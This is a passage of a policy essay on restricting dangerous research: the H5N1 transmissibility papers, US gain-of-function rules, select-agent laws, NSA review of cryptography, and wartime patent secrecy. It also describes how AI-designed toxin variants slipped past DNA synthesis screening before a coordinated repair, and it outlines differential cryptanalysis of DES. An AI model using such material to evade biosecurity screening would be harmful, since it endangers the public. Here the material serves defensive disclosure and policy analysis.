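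The 1985 directive on federally funded research did not provide for partly secret papers. Tu points out that the board had invented a category between open and classified, with no rules for protecting the material or deciding who could see it. Classification would have supplied such rules, but it would have made the material hard to share with foreign health workers, who rarely have American security clearances. It would also have been hard to apply to work done in Rotterdam.

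By then many scientists outside the two laboratories already knew about the methods and results. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, thought the rest would probably leak online. "Information that's not born classified can't be reborn as classified," he told Butler and Ledford for *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. He called controls at the publication stage "utterly futile", but he also thought the government should never have paid for the experiments.

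Vetting would still have given the details to hundreds of scientists, and some of the likeliest attackers might have qualified. The FBI identified Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax in government laboratories for decades, as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters. Tu asks whether such controls would have kept the latest anthrax research from him. They probably would not have, though they might have kept it from many people with weaker credentials.

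These failures do not show that tiered access can never work. The board proposed it after the teams had finished their experiments and told colleagues about them, and nobody had prepared the necessary agreements. The researchers who later found a flaw in the screening of DNA orders arranged tiered access before they published.

### What the two sides predicted

People who wanted to withhold the details feared that publishing the method would make the experiments easier to repeat, even for people who could not have devised them. The board also feared that more laboratories would take up the work, which would make an accidental release more likely. Some opponents of the research thought no plausible benefit could justify even a small chance of a pandemic.

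Supporters of publication expected the details to help with surveillance. Each of the genetic changes Fouchier's team identified had already appeared in natural H5N1 viruses, though not all together. If health laboratories knew which changes to look for, they might notice a dangerous combination before the virus began to spread among people. They could also use the findings to decide how urgently to work on vaccines and drugs.

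Sceptics replied that laboratories collected too few samples to give much warning. They also worried that staff looking for a short list of known changes would miss a virus that had adapted in another way. Kawaoka partly agreed, and suggested watching for the traits that make a virus spread, rather than relying on specific changes.

### The cattle outbreak and the record of misuse

A large outbreak later tested the argument about surveillance. In March 2024 American authorities found H5N1 in dairy cattle, which few people had expected to catch it. By early 2025 they had confirmed 70 human cases in the United States, mostly among dairy and poultry workers. One person had died, and there was no known case of the virus passing between people.

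The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sequenced viruses from infected people and checked them for mutations that earlier research had linked to spread in mammals. It could do this within days of receiving a sample. Supporters of publication had predicted this kind of use. The two ferret studies contributed to the knowledge behind it, but so did many others, and the CDC might have reached much the same assessment without these two.

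The outbreak also supported the sceptics. The virus had probably circulated in cattle for months before anyone identified it, because hardly anyone tested cows for flu. It seems to have spread between cows mainly on milking equipment, whereas the ferret experiments were about spread through the air. Collecting more samples would probably have helped more than knowing better what to look for in them.

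Ordinary surveillance data were also slow to reach scientists. In April 2024 the US Department of Agriculture released a large batch of genetic data from infected animals without the exact collection dates or the states the samples came from, which researchers needed to trace the spread. Nobody had withheld this information for fear of terrorism, but its absence may have done more harm in those weeks than removing details from the ferret papers would have.

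There is no public evidence that anyone has used the two papers to make a weapon. This is only weakly reassuring, because a government might keep such a discovery secret and because the feared event was always expected to be rare. If publication had created a 1 per cent chance each year of a deliberate pandemic, which almost everyone would consider much too high, there would still be about an 87 per cent chance of getting through fourteen years without one. The real risk may have been far lower, because repeating the experiments would have required considerable skill even with the full papers.

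The delay seems to have done little damage. The journals published Kawaoka's paper a little over four months after the board's request became public, and Fouchier's after about six. In that time, no known outbreak went unrecognised because health workers lacked the details. The evidence suggests that publication was useful but less important than its supporters claimed, and the size of the danger remains largely unknown.

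### From controlling papers to controlling research

The dispute persuaded many people that the government should step in before an experiment rather than after it. On 29 March 2012, as the board began its second review, the US government issued a policy that for the first time made federal agencies screen research proposals for possible misuse. It covered seven kinds of experiment on listed pathogens. According to Butler and Ledford, NIH had already found fewer than ten projects that needed further attention. Ebright welcomed the policy but thought it was a serious weakness that nobody independent would check the agencies' decisions.

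In October 2014 the White House paused new funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more deadly in mammals. The pause followed accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, not terrorist misuse of a scientific paper. It ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for projects likely to create a more dangerous pandemic virus. The department later approved further bird flu work by Fouchier and Kawaoka. Critics objected that it kept the reviewers' names and reasoning confidential, which made it hard for other scientists to judge whether the safeguards were adequate.

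A broader policy, announced in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous "gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that could make a biological agent more harmful. The order also called for a new policy. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* followed on 20 July 2026 and replaced the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024.

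The new policy bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or changing which species it can infect. It would therefore probably bar federal funding for both bird flu studies today. If a project might produce one of these outcomes but is not clearly banned, a single review body must examine it before an agency can fund it. This body must provide its members' names and publish a yearly report on its recommendations, though it can leave out sensitive information.

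The policy allows research to be published but gives the government more influence over what appears. A project's safety plan can require scientists to alert journals before they submit a paper, or to limit what they share. These limits become conditions of the grant. The board tried to use the same middle ground between open and classified research in 2011, but scientists now know the conditions before they start. The policy also suggests that journals consider stricter review for such papers.

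Scientists whose work unexpectedly produces a dangerous result covered by the rules must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report it, they can lose federal funding for up to five years. The penalty gives them a good reason to report a dangerous result, but also a reason to avoid experiments that might reveal one. Australian researchers reported such an unexpected result in 2001, after they accidentally created a strain of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice.

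Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, every project that the agency had already flagged stayed on hold until NIH set its own detailed requirements. Agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance. Universities and other institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees.

Reactions to the policy have been mixed. ASM, the main American society of microbiologists, said the policy's broad definitions would impede the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. ASM's chief strategy officer wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even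 some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the vague wording will make the rules harder to understand.

### What earlier controls cost

It is too early to measure the 2026 policy's effect on research, but there is evidence from an earlier set of rules. After the anthrax letters, Congress passed laws in 2001 and 2002 that restricted who could possess dangerous pathogens and toxins known as select agents. Laboratories had to register, the government had to check everyone who handled the agents, and staff had to keep detailed inventories. The laws control access to these agents, and scientists can still publish what they learn. But tiered access to research details could rely on the same kind of vetting, so the burdens of that vetting are relevant here.

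In 2010 Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws. They counted papers, authors, collaborations and research funding, and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the laws did not cover, as a comparison. *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) gives their figures for research papers per million dollars of funding.

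| Subject | Before 2002 | After 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 |

On these figures, an anthrax paper cost almost six times as much after 2002 as before, and an Ebola paper more than twice as much. A *Klebsiella* paper also cost about one and a half times as much, although the laws did not apply to that bacterium. If a general rise of that size affected all three fields, the remaining increase was about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

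Even the extra increase may not be entirely due to the laws. Morse, a CDC scientist who co-chaired the committee behind the first version of the rules in the 1990s, points out that the study did not account for changes in the type of research or the rising cost of animal experiments. Funding also grew enormously after the attacks, and some of it may have gone to slow or expensive projects that produced few papers. The number of papers is also a poor measure of whether the research led to better vaccines or treatments.

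Several feared effects did not appear. The total number of papers rose, and CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports no mass departure of American scientists from the field. No small group of powerful institutions came to control access to it. New researchers entered, though many soon left. Collaboration with foreign scientists declined in anthrax research but not in Ebola research.

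Scientists described delays that counts of papers cannot measure. In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Lisa Hensley, a virologist at a US Army laboratory, said that new staff needed six to nine months to get into a high-security laboratory, compared with about one month in 1998. Her laboratory had also spent nine months trying to get a sample from Germany of a virus that had killed an American soldier in Afghanistan. Army rules and similar laws abroad added to such delays, so the American laws were only partly responsible.

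The benefits are even harder to measure, because there are no comparable figures from before the laws. Laboratories reported no thefts of select agents between 2004 and 2010, and only one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments. Most of the researchers affected seem to have accepted the need for rules. In one survey, 93.4 per cent said the government should regulate these agents.

Arturo Casadevall and David Relman, two microbiologists, warned that the controls could slow work on vaccines and treatments and leave people more vulnerable to attacks and natural epidemics. Both sat on the board that voted unanimously in 2011 to withhold the bird flu details. They evidently knew that restrictions could harm safety research but still thought this case justified one.

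## A flaw in the screening of DNA orders, repaired before publication

American laws on select agents govern who may keep a dangerous organism. Someone who cannot get one might try to order its DNA instead, from a company that makes DNA to its customers' designs. Biologists routinely use these companies. To study a protein, a scientist sends in the sequence that encodes it and receives a vial of the DNA within days.

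The companies therefore check who the customer is and whether the order matches anything on a list of known hazards. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at the DNA company Twist Bioscience, said on a Microsoft podcast that the industry has accepted this responsibility since at least 2010. He chairs the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, in which more than 40 companies and organisations from ten countries, many of them competitors, agree on how to screen orders. The American guidance behind these checks has been voluntary.

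In 2023 two Microsoft researchers, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, found that the screening software could miss some proteins designed with AI. They and ten colleagues published the study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, in Science on 2 October 2025. By then the makers had repaired the software.

### From discovery to repair

Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wanted a concrete case for a workshop on AI and biosecurity in October 2023. He and Wittmann used freely available AI tools to design thousands of altered versions of the poison ricin, but made none of the proteins. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* recounts that they then went to the heads of two large DNA companies, Twist and Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT), and asked to test the designs against the companies' checks. Almost all the designs passed.

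Microsoft next showed the result to a few trusted contacts, including some in the US government. A biosecurity lead at the White House science office called it the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a computer security term for a flaw that defenders do not yet know about. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that a National Security Council official came to the workshop carrying the paper and told Horvitz that he probably did not want to distribute it.

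Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff and set up a small emergency team like those software companies use for serious flaws. Its members came from the University of Birmingham, the non-profit IBBIS, and the companies Twist, IDT, RTX BBN Technologies, Battelle and Aclid. Jacob Beal, a scientist at RTX BBN, which makes screening software, pressed the group on whom they could safely tell. The group decided that anyone able to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to include.

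Wittmann says that the main screening systems had a first repair within a week or two. But the engineers had worked on only one poison, ricin, and the repair might have missed altered versions of anything else. The team therefore extended the test to 72 proteins, of which 62 were toxins, most of them under export control or similar restrictions, and ten came from viruses. They used computer predictions to pick the designs most likely to work like the originals. Before the repair, the tools differed widely in how many of these designs they caught, and some caught hardly any. Afterwards, they caught almost all of them.

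This work took ten months, and the rest of the industry heard nothing until it was nearly over.

| When | Who learned of the weakness |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Twist and IDT, then a few officials and the makers of the main screening software |
| About July 2024 | The other members of the consortium, who also learned where to get the repair |
| December 2024 | The public, from an early version of the paper with many details left out |
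| October 2025 | The public, from the fuller paper in Science |

The other DNA companies waited about nine months to hear of the flaw. Those that used one of the updated systems may have had some protection earlier without knowing why. The rest went on trusting checks that the team knew to be weak, and an early warning might have led them to vet their customers more carefully. But a warning to some 40 organisations could easily have leaked, and in the first weeks the team had no fix to offer. No misuse of the flaw in those months is publicly known. Diggans recalls that the members were grateful to hear of the problem and the solution together, though he had known about the problem from the start.

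### Deciding what to print

The repair took much less time than the argument about publishing. Wittmann says the team wrote the paper within a month, expanded it within two, and then spent one and a half to two years deciding what it should include.

They consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts, and got contradictory advice. Some thought nobody should share such findings, because an engineered pandemic could be so destructive, while others thought nobody could build defences without them. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) records Diggans's complaint that the most cautious reviewers tended to have too much influence, because authors kept removing material until every reviewer was satisfied. The disagreement was hard to settle with evidence, because to find out how dangerous the designs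 were, somebody would have had to make them and test whether they worked as weapons.

Science rejected the first version because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce, and its reviewers wanted some of the details the authors had withheld. The bird flu papers had reached a similar impasse in 2012, when nobody had a working way to share details selectively, so this time the authors set out to build one.

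The team began by asking how much each piece of information would add to what a malicious person could already do with public tools. If it added little, they published it. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS, a co-author, says the team restored a lot of information between the early version of December 2024 and the final paper. The paper describes the weakness and how the team tested the software, and it includes charts of the tools' performance before and after the repair. The original ricin study is in an appendix.

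### How the withheld material is shared

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) holds the rest. It is based in Geneva and launched in 2024, after the World Economic Forum and the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for a common screening system. It also gives away screening software, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

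The authors sorted the sensitive material into three tiers. The first contains the designed sequences. The second adds a record of which sequences the software caught, and so would be more useful to an attacker. The third contains the code that produced the designs.

A researcher who wants any of this applies to IBBIS and gives a name, an affiliation and a purpose. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement, which includes a promise of secrecy, before they receive anything. Alexanian describes the vetting as a search for reasons to refuse someone. A scientist at a recognisable institution with a plausible purpose should get access without much trouble, and a person without an institution can explain why they have none. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why it refused them and invites them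 to reply, whereas an inventor under an American secrecy order gets much less explanation.

The authors also gave IBBIS an endowment, which The Tech credits to Horvitz, to pay for storing the material and running the committee indefinitely. The model was the endowment of a long-running study of AI at Stanford University. Under the terms, IBBIS may release material once the risk has subsided, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft describes no outside body that would audit the committee's decisions.

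### What defenders gained

DNA companies gained better software, which Microsoft says is now used worldwide. They also gained persuasive evidence. Alexanian found that protein designers who had read several papers about the biological risks of AI were more convinced by this one because it contained data.

In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, the same team (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) gave four repaired tools a harder test and again placed the sensitive data with IBBIS. Two tools performed well without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous designs and the other raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better.

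This is encouraging, but the test included only designs that at least three of the four screening tools had caught in the original study, so it could not show how the tools would do with those that had got through. Wittmann and colleagues also cite a laboratory study of harmless proteins, which suggests that current design tools may not be good enough to produce a protein that both works and escapes the repaired software. If so, the original weakness may have been less dangerous than the first results implied. They expect design tools to improve, however, and warn that existing screening software would then stop working. Several groups have started on replacements, but none is ready for use.

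A repair also does nothing at a company that does not screen its orders. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for 2030 for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. One is for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers. Another is "strategic ambiguity", or keeping would-be attackers from learning which suppliers might let an order through.

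If 80 per cent of suppliers screened their orders and 90 per cent of those recognised a dangerous one, a supplier chosen at random would stop a dangerous order 72 per cent of the time. Someone with a list of the suppliers that do not screen could avoid the check entirely.

But because of the same ambiguity, honest buyers cannot learn which suppliers are careless, and those suppliers avoid embarrassment. Wittmann and colleagues likewise identify the makers of the four tools only by number. They point out that choosing a tool is risky for a DNA company because the tools vary so much in performance, yet a company that reads the paper cannot tell which one to buy.

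The US government may partly solve this. A policy of 5 November 2026 will require scientists with federal life-science funding to buy DNA only from suppliers whose screening system the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NIST will also test systems and suppliers by trying to get past them. A buyer could then rely on an official verdict without seeing the details of any failure. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, and NIST's part depends on funding.

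### Whether a private body can do this job

IBBIS succeeded where the US government had failed in 2012, at least in that it had a working system on the day the paper came out. It can admit foreign scientists without requiring an American security clearance, which matters for an industry spread over ten or more countries. Because of the endowment, its committee also does not depend on a legislature for a yearly budget.

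IBBIS has limited powers, though. It can enforce a non-disclosure agreement only after a leak, when the material is already out. And vetting that relies on a good affiliation would probably not stop an insider like the anthrax researcher Bruce Ivins. A government could check backgrounds more thoroughly and impose criminal penalties, but it would give fewer people access.

The arrangement is also rather inward-looking. Alexanian works for IBBIS and co-wrote both papers whose data it guards, and according to The Tech, another author is paying for the arrangement. That is understandable in a first attempt, since few people know the material well enough to judge its dangers. It would be a poor basis for a permanent institution, because a rival researcher who was refused access could appeal only to the committee.

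Most research groups could not pay for something similar. Jamie Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative told the National Academies workshop that such systems would be expensive, and that academics and small start-ups would need help from government funders. Valda Vinson, an editor at Science, wanted less well-funded scientists to have a say in the rules, because they could otherwise be shut out.

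Encryption can replace vetting people for some purposes. SecureDNA, a free screening system that began at the MIT Media Lab in 2019, encrypts both the customer's order and the list of hazards and compares them in encrypted form. A DNA company can therefore use the list without being able to read it. This works when people only need to check orders against the list, but it would not help a researcher who has to study the dangerous designs to build better software.

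### A finding that nobody can repair

The DNA team could keep the flaw secret for a limited time because they expected to fix it. Coordinated disclosure is supposed to end the secrecy once a flaw is repaired, so if no repair is possible, waiting for one would keep the flaw secret forever.

Tiered access can still work in such a case, but a leak would do more damage. If the original designs leaked from IBBIS today, they would mostly be useful against suppliers with outdated software or none. The recipe for a dangerous virus would remain useful as long as people lacked immunity or good treatments. A committee guarding that recipe would have good reason to admit far fewer people, and might never be able to release it.

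A general warning can still be worth publishing. In July 2026, Wittmann and colleagues warned that better design tools would defeat the current software and that nothing was ready to replace it. An attacker learns little from this, because the better design tools do not exist yet. But software makers learn that they need to hurry, and DNA companies have a reason to rely more on what they know about their customers. Alexanian also wants AI developers to tell the screening companies about new discoveries before publishing them.

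That would require a much faster process than the one in 2023. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi explain in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that a weakness in one screening tool tends to be present in the others, so their makers have to respond together. A consortium founded in 2024 has already taken part in several such responses. It has agreements for sharing the data and is setting up a permanent group to coordinate responses. Diggans would like the Microsoft study repeated every six months, because the design tools it tested were two years old when the paper appeared.

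## American control of cryptographic research, 1975 to 1982

By 1974, IBM and the National Security Agency (NSA) knew of a powerful way to break ciphers. They strengthened one cipher against it but told no other designers, and outsiders did not work it out until about 1990. The makers of DNA screening software, by contrast, shared the 2023 flaw with one another so that each could repair its own product.

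The NSA reads foreign governments' messages and protects those of the United States. These two jobs conflict when somebody publishes a good cipher, because American banks and foreign armies can both use it. Until the 1970s the conflict seldom arose, since few people outside government studied cryptography. Then computers began to carry commercial data, and university researchers became interested.

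### The letter of July 1977

In November 1976 Martin Hellman of Stanford University and his student Whitfield Diffie published the first public account of public-key encryption. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT described RSA, a practical version based on factoring. In a formerly top-secret history, the NSA admits that it had seen Rivest's application for government funding, but says the wording was too general for anyone to anticipate the discovery.

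In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. He warned that publishing papers on cryptography could break arms export law. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. Wallerstein (1982) notes in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that a Senate committee accepted that he had acted on his own. According to the agency's history, he did act on his own but had already been promoting the same idea internally.

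Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer whether he could publish. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) recounts that the lawyer thought publication was legal and promised that the university would defend Hellman, but said it could not pay his fine or go to jail for him if he lost. Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present papers. On the lawyer's advice, they stood on the stage while Hellman, who had tenure, spoke for them, and nobody was prosecuted.

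Hellman had earlier tried to prevent this kind of trouble by asking the NSA which subjects to avoid. Its staff would not tell him, so a researcher who wanted to cooperate had no way to know how.

### The secrecy orders of 1978

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and the university applied for a patent in October 1977. Six months later he received a secrecy order. If he disclosed the principles of his invention to anyone but federal agents, he risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The letter gave no reason and no end date, and did not say whether he could appeal, although the Invention Secrecy Act allowed it.

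Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler that they planned to sell. The NSA's experts had disagreed about the order, according to an internal article quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). Two of the agency's directorates, including the one that protected American communications, saw no need for secrecy. One official pointed out that the device used well-known techniques and that it was too late "to try to close the door". But the directorate that intercepted foreign messages wanted the order, and Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, decided to err on the side of national security.

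Both inventors protested publicly, and the government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's in October. The orders lasted only months, so they probably did little technical harm. They also protected very little, since the newspapers had made both inventions far better known than a patent would have.

### Reviewing papers before publication

Inman first tried to get a new law. His lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years, with prison for anyone who disobeyed. Congress and President Carter's administration wanted fewer controls on trade, and the bill failed.

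The admiral then turned to persuasion. At the University of California, Berkeley, he argued fruitlessly with the faculty for an hour, until a vice chancellor asked them how they would deal with the problem if the admiral were telling the truth. The discussion led to a study group under the American Council on Education. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's chief lawyer. None of them sought security clearances for the task, so they had to work on the assumption that some secrecy was needed.

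The group rejected compulsory review. Under the voluntary system agreed in 1981, authors could send a paper to the NSA at the same time as they sent it to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and, as far as it could, explain any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. The author could still ignore the committee's conclusion.

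Davida was the only member who voted against the plan. He thought it was too hard to separate basic research from knowledge about real systems, and feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. Although review was voluntary, Inman warned that the agency would take legal action if researchers did not cooperate, according to *Moths to the Flame*. Scientists with government grants had less choice. When the National Science Foundation funded Adleman in December 1980, it required him to report any result that might need classification and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to this wording and negotiated different terms for Rivest.

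By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It found security problems in two, and settled both to the authors' satisfaction. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) found that the agency had asked for only a few changes since the system began, and that the system seemed to have had no lasting effect on academic research. It described the system as still in effect, but Inman recalled that it broke down after about a decade, as uses for cryptography multiplied.

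The reviewers sometimes helped authors. In 1986 Shamir and his colleagues applied for a patent on a new kind of electronic signature, and the Army had a secrecy order placed on the application when it was already too late to keep the work secret. According to the NSA's history, the agency helped lift an order on one of Shamir's applications, probably this one, and he thanked the agency for it.

Review worked partly because the field was small and the NSA understood the papers better than almost anyone. Wallerstein counted a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and fewer than 100 papers a year. The agency was still dissatisfied because it feared that a "blockbuster" paper would reach a journal's reviewers before NSA staff could stop it. Review also did not give outsiders the knowledge that the NSA had and they lacked.

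### The DES cipher and its short key

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, asked companies for a cipher to protect unclassified government data. IBM submitted an improved version of Lucifer, a cipher it had been developing for bank cash machines. This version became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, in 1977, and by the early 1990s it was the most widely used cipher in the world.

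The NSA privately helped IBM develop DES. Its officials wanted a cipher that could be broken only by a very expensive search through all the keys. They helped strengthen DES against other attacks, but tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. The two sides settled on 56 bits, so a full search took 256 times as much work as the NSA had wanted, but only 1/256 as much as it would have with a 64-bit key.

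Anyone could see that the key was short, and Hellman and Diffie campaigned against it. In 1979 Inman said it was "totally false" that the NSA had tampered with the standard to weaken it. The agency's own account of the bargaining shows that his denial was at best misleading.

IBM published the whole cipher but would not explain how it had chosen the tables inside it. Critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a trap door in the tables that would let it read messages without the key. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, published the real reason in 1994.

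### How differential cryptanalysis works

*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) describes the method that IBM had kept secret. DES scrambles a message in blocks of 64 bits, over 16 rounds. In each round it combines half of the block with part of the key, then looks up the result in eight tables called S-boxes. Each S-box turns six bits into four.

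Someone who knows a message but not the key soon loses track of it, because unknown key bits enter at every table. Differential cryptanalysis avoids this by following two messages, m and m′, and looking only at where they differ. DES adds the key bits, k, with an operation written ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they are the same. If both messages meet the same key bits, the key cancels out:

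(m ⊕ k) ⊕ (m′ ⊕ k) = m ⊕ m′

The attacker therefore knows how the inputs to a table differ without knowing the key. Some output differences are more common than others. For one input difference in the first S-box, the same output difference appears in 8 of the 32 possible pairs, whereas an even spread would give two. An attacker can guess that the likely difference occurred, follow it into the next round, and guess again. If the two encrypted messages differ in the predicted way, the guesses were probably right, and the attacker can work out some of the key.

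The chances multiply, so a long chain of bets rarely succeeds. The best pattern against DES disturbs three neighbouring tables in every second round and none in between. It survives each disturbed round with probability

7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192, or about 1 in 234.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who rediscovered the method, found ways to avoid betting on some of the first and last rounds. That left twelve rounds, six of them disturbed, so the attacker needs about

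(8192/35)⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2⁴⁷ messages.

*Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES*, by Biham and Shamir, gives the same figure of 2⁴⁷. Trying keys one by one takes 2⁵⁵ attempts on average, half of the 2⁵⁶ possible keys. Biham and Shamir's attack was the first published attack on the full cipher to take fewer steps than that, and it takes 1/256 as many.

Coppersmith objects that the steps are not comparable. An attacker can try keys on their own computers, but has to get the victim's machine to encrypt all 2⁴⁷ blocks, which total more than a million billion bytes. At a million bytes a second, that would take about 36 years, so trying every key was still the better plan for a real attacker.

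This resulted from careful design. Under IBM's rules, no input difference could produce the same output difference in more than 8 of the 32 pairs, so each disturbed table multiplied the attacker's work by at least four. Other rules made small changes spread to more tables in the next round. DES users thus benefited from the secret without knowing it.

### What the silence protected and what it cost

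Coppersmith says that IBM kept quiet after discussions with the NSA. Publishing the design rules would have revealed the method, which worked against many ciphers, and reduced the United States' advantage over other countries. Presumably the NSA could read some foreign messages this way, or hoped to. The public record does not show which ones, so outsiders cannot measure the benefit.

The harm to other designers is easier to see. The Japanese company NTT proposed a cipher called FEAL in the 1980s. In 1990 Sean Murphy published an attack on a four-round version that needed only 20 chosen messages, compared with some 140 trillion for DES. Biham and Shamir later applied the method to many other designs, including Lucifer and Khafre. Khafre was designed by Ralph Merkle, who had stood silently on the stage at Cornell. NTT and Merkle could have followed rules like IBM's if they had known them.

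There seems to be no public record of a theft or lost secret caused by these weaknesses. Most banks used DES, and researchers broke several of the other ciphers before they were widely used. The harm was therefore mostly wasted design work and an unknown amount of badly protected data.

The silence may also have left DES weaker than it could have been. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui found a related attack, linear cryptanalysis, which needed about a tenth as much text and did not require the attacker to choose the messages. IBM had partly guarded against it, but Coppersmith recalled that the design criteria did not include a stronger rule that would have helped more. If academics had been studying such attacks since 1974, one of them might have suggested that rule.

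Secrecy also damaged trust in the cipher. By 1976 Hellman, Diffie and others had worked out several of IBM's rules from the published tables. They could see that the tables were not random, but they did not know what the pattern was for. IBM could have answered the suspicion of a trap door only by revealing the method. Many people therefore worried about the tables for nearly 20 years, although the NSA had helped to strengthen them.

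The decision was defensible in 1974, because governments were the main users of ciphers and IBM had protected the one cipher that American businesses were likely to buy. It became harder to defend in the 1980s, as more companies designed their own ciphers. Some officials saw the problem early, and a report for NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, warned that vulnerable civilian systems might increasingly threaten national security.

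Inman later came to a similar view. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign buyers had taken up strong encryption more slowly than he had feared, so the damage to intelligence had been smaller. He said that if he faced the decision again, he would ask how quickly researchers could produce systems to protect companies' information as well as the government's. But the controls he had supported, including limits on exports, may have partly caused the slow uptake.

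### Public-key encryption in Britain

British government cryptographers had invented public-key encryption before the Americans. At GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, James Ellis showed in 1970 that it was possible in principle. Clifford Cocks found a method in 1973 that was essentially RSA, and Malcolm Williamson soon found another that resembled Diffie and Hellman's. GCHQ kept their work secret until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

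The NSA knew of the discovery. In its history, the agency complains that the RSA paper disclosed a technique that people doing classified work had found about five years earlier and still regarded as secret.

This secret was a method of protection, not a way to break anything. Civilians would later need it for dealings between strangers, such as internet shopping. They went without it for only about four years, because the MIT group found it independently in 1977. Few people had networked computers then, so the delay probably did the public little harm. Because the method was already in print, the next 20 years of silence protected hardly anything and mainly deprived the British inventors of credit.

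Secrecy may also have slowed the intelligence agencies' own learning. Outside researchers spent the years after 1977 testing RSA and finding uses for it, and a small group working in secret would have taken longer to learn as much. The NSA later adopted the technique for its own secure telephones.

### What wartime secrecy orders did to invention

Davida's and Nicolai's orders were too brief to show how secrecy affects later research. The Second World War provides much better evidence, because the Patent Office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders and then cancelled nearly all of them on 30 November 1945. The orders covered inventions including radar, synthetic rubber and cipher machines.

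Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, identified 8,475 of the applications in government archives, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. Officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, so he used the mass cancellation rather than a direct comparison of secret and open patents. An invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one from 1945 for only months. If secrecy slowed later work, the older secret patents should have fewer successors, compared with open patents of the same age and type.

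For companies outside the main government research programme, he found that later patents were nearly 15 per cent more likely to cite a secret patent filed in 1945 than one filed in 1940. There was no such pattern for inventions that officials had considered for secrecy but left open, which suggests that secrecy itself made the difference. The pattern was also absent for the government's own research contractors, who could get permission to share secret work.

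The gap appeared mainly in patents filed three or four years after the secret one and then faded. Gross concludes that a generation of follow-on inventions never appeared, but that people did not permanently forget the original ideas.

Companies that had received many secrecy orders were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without a government customer. Some may have kept inventing but relied on trade secrets, which would not appear in patent records. Products also reached customers later. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new technical terms and found almost none from secret patents in 1944 or 1946, though the difference from other new terms had disappeared by 1949.

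The orders seem to have kept the inventions secret. New words from the titles of secret patents became noticeably more common in books and other patents only from 1945. We cannot tell from this whether Germany or Japan could have used the inventions, but it shows that a secrecy order can work when inventors are willing to obey it.

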